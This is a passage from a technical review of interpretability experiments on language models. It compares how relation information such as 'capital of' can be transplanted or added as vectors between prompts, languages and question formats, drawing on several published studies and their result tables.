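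These are almost exactly the layers at which the donor's answer takes over in the table above. So the relation stops moving alone once the final position has received the necessary information from the subject. If the state is transplanted before that point, the later layers still combine it with information from "Germany". After that point, the state already contains what the model retrieved from "France", and the information remaining at "Germany" makes little difference.

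*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports the same change at the subject's position in questions like "What is the capital of Italy?". Replacing the states over "Italy" with states over "France" made the models answer Paris at layers up to a clear transition point. At later layers the models still answered Rome, so the final position must have obtained the information about Italy by then.

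Both experiments keep the relation fixed. They show where the subject has influence, but testing whether the subject can be moved without the relation requires prompts that differ in both subject and relation.

### Moving the relation words instead

Wang and Xu ran such a test at the positions of the words themselves. To transplant the relation, they took a donor prompt with a different subject and copied its state at the last relation word over the states at all the receiver's relation words, in roughly the first ten layers. They did the same for the subject words in roughly the first fourteen layers, using a donor with a different relation. They then counted how often the model gave the same answer as when the words are replaced in the prompt itself.

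| What they replaced | Relation first in the prompt | Subject first in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Relation words | 92.3–93.7% | 93.2–94.9% |
| Subject words | 92.4–97.1% | 95.3–97.3% |
| Relation and subject words | 89.2–92.5% | 88.5–92.7% |
| Final position, late layers | 99.1–100% | 99.3–100% |

The ranges cover six relations. In the last two rows, success means that the model gave the donor's own answer.

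The results for prompts with the relation first provide little evidence about separability, because the causal mask prevents the relation words from attending to the subject. In "Given France, its capital is", the word "capital" can attend to "France", so its state could contain information about the subject. The swap worked at least as well with the subject first for five of the six relations, and nearly as well for the sixth, so any information the relation words pick up from the donor's subject seldom affects the answer.

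Unlike a transplant at the final position, replacing the relation words removes the receiver's relation at its source, so later layers have no intact "official language of" to draw on. This may partly explain why these rates are higher than those of Wang and colleagues, although the two studies also differ in their prompts and scoring. The effect of a swap at the relation words fades in the upper layers because the final position has already received the relation information, whereas the effect of a swap at the final position grows until the model gives the donor's answer.

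Wang and Xu treat the near-perfect score in the bottom row as evidence that the late final-position state acts like a function's return value. However, their range for this state extends to layer 31, the last layer in both of their models, where copying is guaranteed, so the score could hardly have been lower. Wang and colleagues and Agarwal report late-layer rates that are more informative, because they also cover transplants with several layers left to run.

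The subject-word results suggest that the subject can also be moved without its relation, if the transplant is made at the subject's position. Chen and colleagues found less complete transfer with a finer measure. They swapped one software product for another in questions about attributes such as its programming language, and recorded how the states halfway through the network changed. They then added that change to the states for a question about the product's developer, and compared the resulting shift in the answers' probabilities with the shift from changing the name in the question itself. The error was 45 percent lower than that of predicting no change in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 49 percent lower in a Llama model with 1 billion.

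In the plain text format that Chen and colleagues used first, most of what carried over in these small models was a shift common to both questions. The part that should favour a developer in one question and a programming language in the other did not carry over reliably. They caution against comparing their figures directly with those of Wang and Xu, who count matching answers and replace states instead of adding changes to them. A swap can produce the right top answer but reproduce the other probabilities poorly, so the high rates in the table don't mean that swapping states has the same effect as retyping the words.

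### What the experiments establish together

The studies support each other partly because they differ so much.

| Study | State replaced | Models | Number of pairs | Score | Relation transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variengien and Winsor | Final position | 18, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters | 100 per task | Probability relative to an ordinary prompt | At least 70% of normal in 98 of 106 combinations |
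| Wang and colleagues | Final position | Probably Mistral-7b-instruct | Up to 110 per relation | Top-ranked token | 82–91%, averaged over layers 9–17 |
| Agarwal | Final position | Four, from about 3 to 8 billion | Apparently 132 | Generated answer | 79–86% at the best layer |
| Wang and Xu | Relation words | Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b | Not stated | Agreement with the retyped prompt | 92–95% |

The rates are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues average over nine layers, including some at the edges of the successful range, so their best single layer may do better than 86 percent. Agarwal picks the best layer of each model after seeing the results, which raises the figure slightly. The count of 110 pairs for Wang and colleagues assumes that each of the eleven subjects served as a donor. Those pairs use only eleven donor states per relation, so they are not fully independent.

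In all three final-position studies, as the transplant moves to higher layers, the model first keeps its original answer (or at least shows no transfer), then applies the donor's relation to the original subject, and then copies the donor's answer. The studies find this order whether the subject comes before or after the relation, and in models from several developers. A single donor state, with no averaging to remove its subject, can change the relation in roughly four out of five pairs or more. This is good evidence that the relation can be moved without the subject for simple factual prompts in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models is more limited because it comes from Variengien and Winsor's two factual sets.

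The evidence is also limited to the middle layers and to the state's effect on the answer. The same experiments show that by the late layers, the relation can no longer be moved from the final position without the subject.

A transplant can fail even when the donor's subject has no influence, so the rate of relation transfer alone doesn't measure how well the relation separates from the subject. If Agarwal's total is 132, Llama-3-8B failed to show relation transfer in 28 cases at its best layer and gave the donor's answer in none of them, while Phi-2 failed in only 18 but gave the donor's answer in 15 of those. Phi-2 therefore has the higher transfer rate, even though the donor's subject carries over more often than in Llama-3-8B.

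## Adding a relation vector instead of replacing the state

A full transplant discards everything in the receiver's final-position state, including anything about the receiver's subject that has already reached it. The alternative is to keep that state and add a vector to it:

$$\tilde{x}_n^{\ell} = x_n^{\ell}(s_2, r_2) + \alpha v$$

The experimenter derives a vector $v$ from donor prompts, multiplies it by a chosen number $\alpha$, and adds the result to the receiver's state. The remaining layers then run as usual. If $\alpha = 1$ and $v$ is the donor's state minus the receiver's, this is the same as replacing the receiver's state with the donor's. With other vectors, the receiver's own relation code stays in the state unless $v$ contains something that cancels it.

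Adding a vector requires choosing a strength $\alpha$, which a plain transplant does not. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model will still answer "German", and if it is too large, the vector can obscure information that later layers need. Unlike replacements, additions at several layers also accumulate, so adding the vector after both layer 12 and layer 13 adds it twice.

### What the vector contains

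Researchers obtain $v$ in four main ways: from one donor's state, from the average state of many donors with the same relation, from the difference between the averages for two relations, or from the summed outputs of a few attention heads. To compare them, it helps to split the final-position state at a given layer into parts:

$$x(s, r) = c + u_r + w_s + z_{s,r}$$

Here $c$ is common to all the prompts (for instance, they all end in "is"), $u_r$ depends only on the relation, $w_s$ only on the subject, and $z_{s,r}$ on the combination of the two. One can always write the states this way, with $w$ and $z$ averaging to zero over the subjects. If the state represents relation and subject separately, $z$ is small.

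Now take the average state for capitals and the average state for languages over the same set of countries. The subject parts cancel within each average, and $c$ cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other:

$$v = \bar{x}(\text{capital}) - \bar{x}(\text{language}) = u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{language}}$$

Adding this with $\alpha = 1$ to the state of "The official language of Germany is" gives

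$$x(\text{Germany}, \text{language}) + v = c + u_{\text{capital}} + w_{\text{Germany}} + z_{\text{Germany}, \text{language}}$$

The state of "The capital of Germany is" differs from this only in its last term, which is $z_{\text{Germany}, \text{capital}}$. So if $z$ is small, the model should answer "Berlin". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the sum would contain half of each relation's part.

The other vectors do not remove the request for a language:

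| Vector added to "The official language of Germany is" | Relations in the sum | Subjects in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One donor's state (capital of France) | Capital and language | France and Germany |
| Average state for capitals | Capital and language | Germany |
| Average for capitals minus average for languages | Capital | Germany |
| Average outputs of selected heads on capital prompts, summed | Language, plus whatever those heads contribute for capitals | Germany |

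The first two also add $c$ a second time, which may produce a state unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

Subtraction sometimes isolates one part of a task well. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by adding the vectors for repeating the last item and giving the first item's capital, then subtracting the vector for repeating the first item. The combined vector worked in 60 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for a vector taken directly from examples of the task and 32 percent for the model with ten worked examples in its prompt. But the same method worked in only 7 percent of cases for antonyms and 6 percent for translation into French.

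### Origins in task vectors and function vectors

The idea of moving an operation between prompts as a vector dates from 2023. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 medium for the capital of Poland after giving it one worked example. When they converted the final-position state after layer 18 into vocabulary scores, "Poland" ranked first. The MLP in layer 19 then changed the top prediction to "Warsaw".

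They took the output of that one MLP and used it in place of the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 on other prompts. They left the residual stream itself in place, so the vector was added to it. The new prompts repeated strings such as "table mug free China", which led the model to predict "China" next and contained no hint about capitals. On average, the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place among the model's predictions, and came first in 21.3 percent of cases. The vector had no real effect for about 37 percent of countries, and occasionally the model predicted the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The vector came from a run about Poland but could still produce "Beijing", so it did more than promote "Warsaw".

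Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, which include capitals but not official languages, because several countries can share a language. The vector also acts late in the model, on a state that already contains the country's name, so it may not be the same as the relation code found in the middle layers of larger models.

In October 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson published *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave models a list of worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a dummy query. They saved the state at the last token, then overwrote the last token's state with it in a prompt that contained only a new query. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80 to 90 percent of the models' accuracy with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, they reached 10 to 20 percent.

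A task vector in this sense therefore replaces the state. Hendel and colleagues also tested it on receiver prompts whose examples showed a different task. When the prompt contained examples of the past tense but the vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77 to 78 percent of the time.

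Todd and colleagues introduced the method of adding such vectors to the state. They first averaged the final-position state over many prompts with examples. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model produce antonyms for 24.3 percent of words given without examples. They then found that adding the summed outputs of ten attention heads worked much better. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks, with each vector added at layer 9. The percentages cover only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.

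| Vector added | Query alone | Query after examples with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| Average state | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |

Adding the average state worked poorly, whereas Hendel and colleagues, who also tested GPT-J, got better results using nearly the same kind of vector as a replacement. The tasks and layers differ, but whole states seem to work better when they replace the receiver's state than when they are added to it. The reason may be that much of a whole state is unrelated to the task, so adding it mostly interferes. The head outputs leave out much of that unrelated material.

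For capitals alone, the function vector reached 83.2 percent. It also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the capital vector added it continues "you think of Amsterdam". Adding a function vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the layers above it rather than simply pushing the output towards an answer.

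### Rewriting the relation in a question

Both of those methods need worked examples. Wang and colleagues instead used states from prompts that name their relation in words. They inserted these states into prompts like "Given Germany," which contain no relation, so their results show that the states can supply a missing relation but not whether they can override an existing one.

In their second application, relation rewriting, the inserted relation competes with the one in the question. They asked a chat model questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?" and inserted a relation state for capitals, making "Berlin" the desired answer. They multiplied the inserted state by a strength factor $\gamma$. For comparison, they inserted no state and instead added a correction to the question: "Actually, I am asking the capital city." For each target relation, they combined ten subjects with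 100 other relations to make 1,000 questions. The table shows accuracy for seven of the eleven relations they report, including the highest and lowest at strength 1.

| Target relation | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1.5$ | $\gamma = 2$ | Correcting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 15.8% |
| Currency of a country | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 12.6% |
| Language of a country | 87.2% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 13.5% |
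| Sport of an athlete | 91.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.4% |
| Country of a food | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 1.8% |
| Headquarters of a company | 85.1% | 87.4% | 86.5% | 5.7% |
| True name of a superhero | 71.5% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 11.9% |

Wang and colleagues probably overwrote the state, although their use of a strength factor suggests addition. They give no formula for the insertion, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the method as "replacing the relational representations", and their results fit that description. If they had added the transplanted state instead, doubling it would have doubled its weight relative to the receiver's own relation, and at least some answers would probably have changed. But no relation's accuracy changed by more than 2.3 percentage points, and accuracy on capitals and currencies didn't change at all.

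Overwriting easily explains the flat results. Models of the Llama and Mistral families rescale each state to a standard length before passing it to an attention head or MLP, so doubling a state's length doesn't change the input to the next layer. It only reduces the relative weight of what later layers add. An addition that was already strong enough at $\gamma = 1$ could also give flat results, so they don't rule out either explanation. Still, it is safer to count relation rewriting as more evidence about replacement.

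The correcting sentence is a weak baseline. It scores only 15.8 percent, although a chat model that reads "What is the currency of Germany? Actually, I am asking the capital city." should normally answer Berlin. The low score is most likely due to the form of the replies. Wang and colleagues say only that they checked whether the output matched the inserted relation. If they looked for the answer at the start, they would have counted a reply beginning "The capital of Germany is" as wrong.

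The inserted state doesn't have this handicap. It comes from the end of a prompt like "Given France, the capital of this country is", where the next word should be the answer, and it seems to encode this as well as the relation. In one example from the paper's appendix, a model with the state for taste inserted began its reply to "Tell me what you know about milk." with "sour, sweet, or bitter", as if it were finishing a sentence that ended in "is". A fairer baseline would add "The answer is" after the correcting sentence. The success rates at $\gamma = 1$ are still informative, but the gap between them and the baseline probably reflects the format of the answers more than the merits of changing a state over changing a prompt.

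Many of the competing relations, such as the viscosity or magnetism of a country, were easy to beat, as in the transplants by Wang and colleagues.

### Steering with differences between relations

For pairs of prompts with the same subject but different relations, Agarwal averaged the differences between their states and added the average at strength 1 in the middle or late layers. Agarwal also built subject directions from pairs with the same relation but different subjects. The table shows the share of cases in which the model switched to the intended answer.

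| Model | Relation direction, middle layers | Relation direction, late layers | Subject direction, middle layers | Subject direction, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.6% | 61.2% | 6.5% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 58.9% | 16.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.0% | 40.7% | 0.9% | 43.0% |
| Phi-2 | 68.2% | 76.4% | 25.3% | 85.9% |

Random directions succeeded in at most 1.5 percent of cases. In the middle layers, the relation directions have the effect predicted by the capital-minus-language calculation in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases. This rate is somewhat below that of full replacement at each model's best layer, except in Llama-3-8B, where the two rates are close.

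The comparison between relation and subject directions is uneven because the relation directions are averages, whereas each subject direction comes from a single pair. Adding the full difference between the states for "capital of Japan" and "capital of France" to the state for France reproduces the state for Japan. If Agarwal applied the subject directions to the pairs they came from, that part of the experiment largely repeats the replacement test.

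In the late layers, a full transplant almost never transfers the relation, because it also brings along the donor's own answer. Adding a relation direction in those layers still worked in 41 to 76 percent of cases. The direction is an averaged difference, so it contains no single donor's answer that could override the relation. Agarwal interprets this as a sign that relation information persists in the late layers, but that the specific answer overrides it when the two conflict.

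Another explanation is that the addition turns one answer into another, without any relation code that later layers use to look up the answer. By the late layers, the state for "The capital of France is" largely represents "Paris", and the state for "The official language of France is" represents "French". The average difference between such states is then roughly a typical capital minus a typical language. Adding that difference to a state that represents "German" could give something close to "Berlin", because both words are connected with Germany. In terms of the earlier equation, $u_{\text{capital}}$ would contain what the names of capitals have in common, and $w_{\text{Germany}}$ would contain what "German" and "Berlin" have in common.

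The contrast with function vectors favours this second reading. Function vectors lose most of their effect in late layers, as expected if they only trigger a later lookup. Agarwal's relation directions lost little of their effect in late layers in Llama-3.2-3B and became more effective there in Phi-2. But the comparison is indirect, because Todd and colleagues used other models and took their function vectors from heads mostly in the early-middle layers.

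Two experiments would help decide between the readings. One is to add the direction after the last layer, where no lookup can follow, so any success must come from arithmetic on answers. The other is to stop the final position from attending to "Germany" after the addition. For both, the direction should come from countries other than those tested, a precaution missing from Agarwal's description. If Germany is one of the $N$ countries averaged, the vector includes the exact difference between the states for Berlin and German, weighted by $1/N$.

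### How much one vector can hold

A relation such as "capital of" runs one way, from countries to cities. Some tasks run both ways, such as switching the case of a letter, which turns "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single task vector can't represent most such tasks.

The argument starts from a simplified transformer, in which a task vector behaves like a single worked example blended from all the examples in the prompt. From one example, this model can learn only a rank-one matrix $W$, which sends every input to a multiple of the same fixed vector. Suppose $W$ sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Then both are multiples of that vector, so $y = kx$ for some number $k$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $x = ky = k^2x$, so $k$ is 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings the model can learn from one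 example are therefore copying an input and reversing its sign.

Real models behave partly as this predicts. In Llama-7B, task vectors changed letters to upper case with 91 percent accuracy and to lower case with 99 percent, but were only 55 percent accurate when the task was to switch whichever case the letter had. They usually produced the right letter, but its case was right only about half the time. With ten examples in the prompt, the model scored 100 percent. Task vectors did well on copying (98 percent) and on antonyms (73 percent), which resemble the two exceptions.

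The averages over groups of tasks are weaker evidence. In Pythia-12B, task vectors inserted into prompts without examples scored 42 percent on two-way tasks and 63 percent on knowledge tasks such as capitals. Ordinary prompts with four examples and no inserted vector scored 58 and 78 percent, almost the same gap. Llama-13B shows the same pattern, with 51 and 69 percent for task vectors and 67 and 85 percent for ordinary prompts. Two-way tasks are evidently harder for these models whether the task comes from a vector or from examples, so the argument rests on individual tasks such as letter case.

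Dong and colleagues overwrote the state, so the limit applies to replacement as well as addition. It matters for tasks in which the input determines which operation is right, because a single vector used for every input would have to contain both operations and a rule for choosing between them. It matters little when the prompt states the relation in words, since a phrase such as "capital of" already fixes the direction.

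Experiments on function vectors support the idea that the vector is a blend of contributions from examples. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted the last token's attention to one example and the query at a time to get a separate vector for each example. In Gemma-2-2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the sum to a prompt without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect. The attention heads gave more weight to examples that fit only one task. For instance, if some examples were consistent with either copying a word or changing its letters, the heads attended more to those that ruled out copying.

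Such vectors work at only a few token positions. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took the states of different tokens in prompts with worked examples and copied each one over the state of the matching token in a prompt without examples. In Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the transfer worked well at the token just before the answer and hardly at all at most other punctuation and formatting tokens, even though a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly at all of these positions. This is a reason to extract relation vectors from the final position, where the model is about to answer, and to insert them there too.

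Some tasks did not transfer well even there. On two counting tasks, the vectors recovered less than half the accuracy that the models had with 32 examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which a state at one token may not capture. On tasks with several answers in a row, the effect often faded after the first answer. When the parts of the answer required different operations, the vector usually covered only the first operation, and the models formed a new representation at the comma before the next part. A vector added at "is" might therefore produce "Berlin" from a prompt about Germany, but not the capital followed by the currency.

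## Is it the same code across languages and wordings?

The clearest successes so far come from English prompts with a narrow range of sentence patterns. A relation code that works on many subjects could still depend on the donor prompt's language or wording. The two need separate tests.

| Claim | What must differ between donor and receiver | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One code serves many subjects | Subject and relation | The donor's relation applied to the receiver's subject |
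| One code serves many wordings | Relation and wording | The same, in whatever form the receiver's wording calls for |
| One code serves many languages | Relation and language | The same, in the receiver's language |

The English transplants already give good support for the claim about subjects. But Agarwal used only fill-in-the-blank prompts and lists ordinary questions and longer contexts as untested.

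Two codes can be the same in function, meaning that one can replace the other without changing the answer, or in form, meaning that the vectors are alike. A transplant tests function, and its result can differ from that of a test of form. Researchers usually test form with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### English donors, receivers in other languages

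Fierro and colleagues ran the main test across languages on three multilingual models, always with an English donor prompt. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only, so a single stack of layers processes the prompt and predicts the next token. mT5 (3.7 billion) is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder processes a sentence with a gap, and its decoder generates the missing words while attending to the encoder's output.

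The answer now depends on the subject, the relation and the output language, and each pairing of prompts keeps one of these fixed.

When the two prompts differ in both relation and subject, as in the usual test of separability, both are in English. Over 1,000 pairs like "The capital of France is" and "The language spoken in Germany is", the models gave answers like Berlin after transplants in the middle layers and answers like Paris after transplants in later layers.

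When the prompts differ in both language and subject, the donor might be "France's capital is" and the receiver "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is). Without a transplant, the model answers "Berlín". If a transplant changes this to the English "Berlin", it has carried over the donor's language but not its subject. "París" would mean that it had carried over the donor's answer without its language.

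The donor and recipient prompts might differ in both language and relation, as when the same donor is transplanted into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is). If the model answers "París", the donor's relation (capital) has transferred but its language (English) has not. The answer "French" means the reverse.

The table adds up the published counts for Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Korean and Arabic receivers. Its Spanish examples represent all seven languages.

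| What differs | Answer | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and relation | París | 359 of 1,199 (29.9%) | 973 of 1,814 (53.6%) | 34 of 1,318 (2.6%) |
| Language and relation | French | 67 of 1,226 (5.5%) | 79 of 1,859 (4.2%) | 124 of 1,304 (9.5%) |
| Language and subject | Berlin | 2,051 of 6,103 (33.6%) | 3,037 of 6,103 (49.8%) | 1,585 of 5,555 (28.5%) |
| Language and subject | París | 110 of 6,211 (1.8%) | 192 of 6,328 (3.0%) | 26 of 5,642 (0.5%) |

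The top row is the evidence for a relation code that works across languages. The model answered with the Spanish spelling, París, which suggests that the request for a capital came from the English donor and the choice of Spanish came from the receiver. If the donor's state had already fixed the output language, the model should have answered Paris.

Because both prompts in that row are about France, the state could instead have contained a language-neutral Paris. But such a state should also produce París in a Spanish prompt about Germany, and in the bottom row this happened in only 1.8 percent of pairs in XGLM and 3 percent in EuroLLM. The state could still have contained a trace of English too weak to override the Spanish words around it.

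The order of the layers supports the same reading. In the two decoder-only models, transplants in the middle layers produce answers like París. Answers like Berlin in a Spanish prompt are most common with transplants in later layers, where the models begin to extract the answer. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the final position first represents the relation and then adds the output language.

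When donor and receiver shared a relation, transplants in the middle layers barely lowered the probability of the receiver's own answer, and for some languages they raised it. For those languages, the code from an English prompt apparently worked better than the one the model had formed from the receiver prompt. *Paths Not Taken* may help explain this. It converted the final-position state of Llama-3.2-3B at layer 16 into vocabulary scores, and a word for the relation ranked first in 43.3 percent of English prompts but only 32.7 percent of prompts in other languages. The relation information appeared at similar layers in English and the other languages, so the model seems to perform the same step more weakly in the other languages.

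The rates in the table are hard to compare with those from the English experiments. They appear to count a pair if the answer came up at any layer, which would make them higher than the rate at any single layer. But the models often can't complete a fact in the receiver's language, which may lower the rates. XGLM completed only 213 Ukrainian facts, far fewer than in English, so it may sometimes have received the relation but been unable to name the city. The pairs also reuse facts. XGLM's 995 Korean pairs with the same relation use only 116 Korean facts that it could complete.

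Success varied widely between languages. When the prompts differed in both language and relation, EuroLLM gave París-type answers 71.4 percent of the time for Korean, 61.7 percent for Russian and 41.7 percent for Spanish, but only 3.9 percent for Vietnamese, which was not in its training data. Vietnamese also had the lowest rate in XGLM, at 9.1 percent, even though XGLM's training data included it.

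### Why mT5 leaves the question open

In mT5, transplants rarely moved the relation or the language alone. The model may represent them together. But they also reach the final position at overlapping layers, about 15 to 21 for the relation and 15 to 19 for the language, so there may be no layer where a transplant would move only one of them.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that the overlap occurs because mT5's decoder has the same finished encoder output available at every layer, so it doesn't need to read the relation and the language at different times. In a decoder-only model, the states at earlier positions change from layer to layer, so the final position can benefit from reading each piece of information at the layer where it is clearest.

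The 28.5 percent of answers like Berlin show that mT5 can combine an English donor's state with a subject from a prompt in another language, but not that the relation moved, because both prompts ask for a capital. A more informative test would pair prompts that differ in subject, relation and language, such as "France's capital is" and "El idioma oficial de Alemania es" (the official language of Germany is). This pair has eight possible answers, one for each combination, and Berlín would show that only the relation had moved. The test would not solve the timing problem in mT5. To solve that, an experimenter would need to change only part of the state.

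### Does the task or the language come first?

Dumas and colleagues found what looks like the opposite order in Llama 2 7B. In their translation prompts, a transplant could change the output language at earlier layers than it could change the word being translated, so they concluded that the model determines the output language first.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the output language in a translation prompt plays the same role as the relation in a factual prompt. In a prompt like "English: 'cloud' – Français:", "Français" specifies what to do with "cloud", just as "capital of" specifies what to do with a country. Fierro and colleagues similarly describe the final-position state as encoding a function, which here is translation into a particular language. In both experiments, the function reaches the final position before its input. Dumas and colleagues studied this order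 only in translation prompts, so their results cannot show whether a relation would arrive before the language.

They also tested whether the model represents a word's meaning independently of language. They averaged the states of one concept over prompts with five different input languages and five different output languages, then inserted the average at the word to be translated in a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the right Chinese word for the concept with a higher probability than after a transplant from a single prompt. If each state mixed the concept with its language, averaging should have made the concept harder to recover. Averaging over different example words with the languages kept fixed did not produce this gain. Averaging over languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

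This result concerns the counterpart of the subject rather than the relation. The same method would suit relation codes well. An experimenter could average the states for "capital of" over several languages and insert the average into a prompt in another language.

When the answer takes on its language is a separate issue, and models may differ in this. In *Paths Not Taken*, the English answer to a Japanese prompt ranked first in the vocabulary scores at about layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. This suggests that Llama-3.2-3B retrieves an English answer and then translates it. Fierro and colleagues, however, found that the output language was already in place when extraction began. Their models had more balanced multilingual training data, which could explain the difference. A transplant that yields París is compatible with either process.

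### Swapping only the operation

A whole-state transplant moves everything at the final position, whether or not it concerns the relation. An experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku changed much less. The researchers decomposed the model's activity into features, components that are each active on a recognisable theme. They then compared prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small".

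A group of features in the middle layers at the final position becomes active just before the model gives an antonym. Suppressing this group and switching on the corresponding synonym features, taken from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small", made the model give a synonym in the language of each prompt. This intervention left the rest of the state in place, so it gives more direct evidence than a transplant does that the representation of the operation itself works across languages.

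The researchers could also change the other two parts. Replacing features for size with features for heat at the word "small" made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing language features in the early layers at the final position changed the language of the answer without changing the operation or the word. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, and some of the language features respond to quotation marks in a particular language, which may be why these features appear earlier than the language signal in the models Fierro and colleagues studied.

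The evidence is narrow because it comes from one set of translated prompts in one model. In all three languages, the swap began to work only when the synonym features reached about four times their activity in the original synonym prompt, and the researchers set them to six times. Either the chosen features make up only part of the normal signal, or the rest of the model's state counteracts the change.

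### Instructions, examples and question formats

Evidence on wording is more mixed. Fierro and colleagues drew their prompts from a set with several phrasings of each relation, so many of their successful transplants were probably between prompts with different wordings, but they did not report results by phrasing. Variengien and Winsor also moved states between questions with different layouts. In their relation-rewriting experiment, Wang and colleagues moved a state from an unfinished statement into a direct question. The transplant worked, but it seemed to carry over the statement's form.

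*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports an extreme case of a prompt's form affecting recall. It describes a model that had learned facts only as statements and was then prompted for them in a list format. Replacing the list prompt's final-position state with the state from the matching statement produced the right answer in about 95 percent of cases. But the swap worked just as well before the first layer, where the state represents only the last token. The obstacle was therefore largely the list prompt's last token, and a relation code cannot explain the swap's success before the first layer.

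Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors for 50 tasks from instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals" and, separately, from worked examples. For each method, they took the 20 attention heads with the largest effect. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is greater than chance would predict, but most of the heads differ.

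Vectors from instructions made models perform the task, raising accuracy on a bare query from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. Each kind of vector worked worse in the setting meant for the other, and the loss was greater for vectors from instructions. Adding both usually beat adding either alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

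Davidson and colleagues also built hybrid vectors by choosing heads with one type of prompt, instructions or examples, and recording those heads' outputs on the other. Heads chosen with instructions usually remained fairly useful on examples, but heads chosen with examples lost more of their usefulness on instructions. The researchers conclude that the two mechanisms partly overlap, though their method cannot rule out a common representation.

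Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) address question format most directly, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models worked examples of seven relations, including antonyms, categories and past tenses, as open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, or multiple-choice prompts in English. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

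They then added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonym examples with examples of translation into French. The query was "salty". The table shows which next token gained most in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
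| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded the language or layout of their source prompts. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so part of what they transferred was a general signal to answer in a foreign language. This effect was negligible in the smaller models.

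The concept vectors come from different attention heads, chosen because their outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same. These vectors are more consistent across formats but had little effect on prompts without examples. They seem able to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests, but not to introduce one.

### The same function in a different form

Vectors at nearly right angles might seem to rule out a shared relation code, but they don't. Suppose that a vector for format $f$ and relation $r$ is the sum of a format part and a relation part:

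$$v_{f,r} = p_f + q_r, \qquad |p_f| = 3, \quad |q_r| = 1$$

If all the parts are at right angles to one another, two vectors with the same format and different relations have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while two with the same relation and different formats have a similarity of 0.1. This resembles the pattern in the function vectors, even though the relation part $q_r$ is identical in every format. A shared abstract representation would show up in the cosine similarity, as Opiełka and colleagues argue it should, only if it made up a large enough part of the vector.

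Their own transplants between formats suggest that some function is shared. In Llama 3.1 70B, they took a single head's average output in one format and put it into prompts with nonsensical examples in another format. In open-ended English prompts, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 when the output came from multiple-choice prompts and by 0.41 when it came from French prompts. The best gain from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts was only 0.02. Most of the heads that mattered were already in the function vectors, and none were among the top concept-vector heads.

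So the claim about wordings holds only in part. A relation representation from one format can work in another, but it may also carry over its original format, and it has little effect in some formats. The claim about languages is better supported for relations stated in words, at least in XGLM, EuroLLM and the small test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The French function vectors come from prompts full of French answers, so they are likely to include the output language and don't contradict this claim. They resemble the later states that Fierro and colleagues transplanted, which already specified English.

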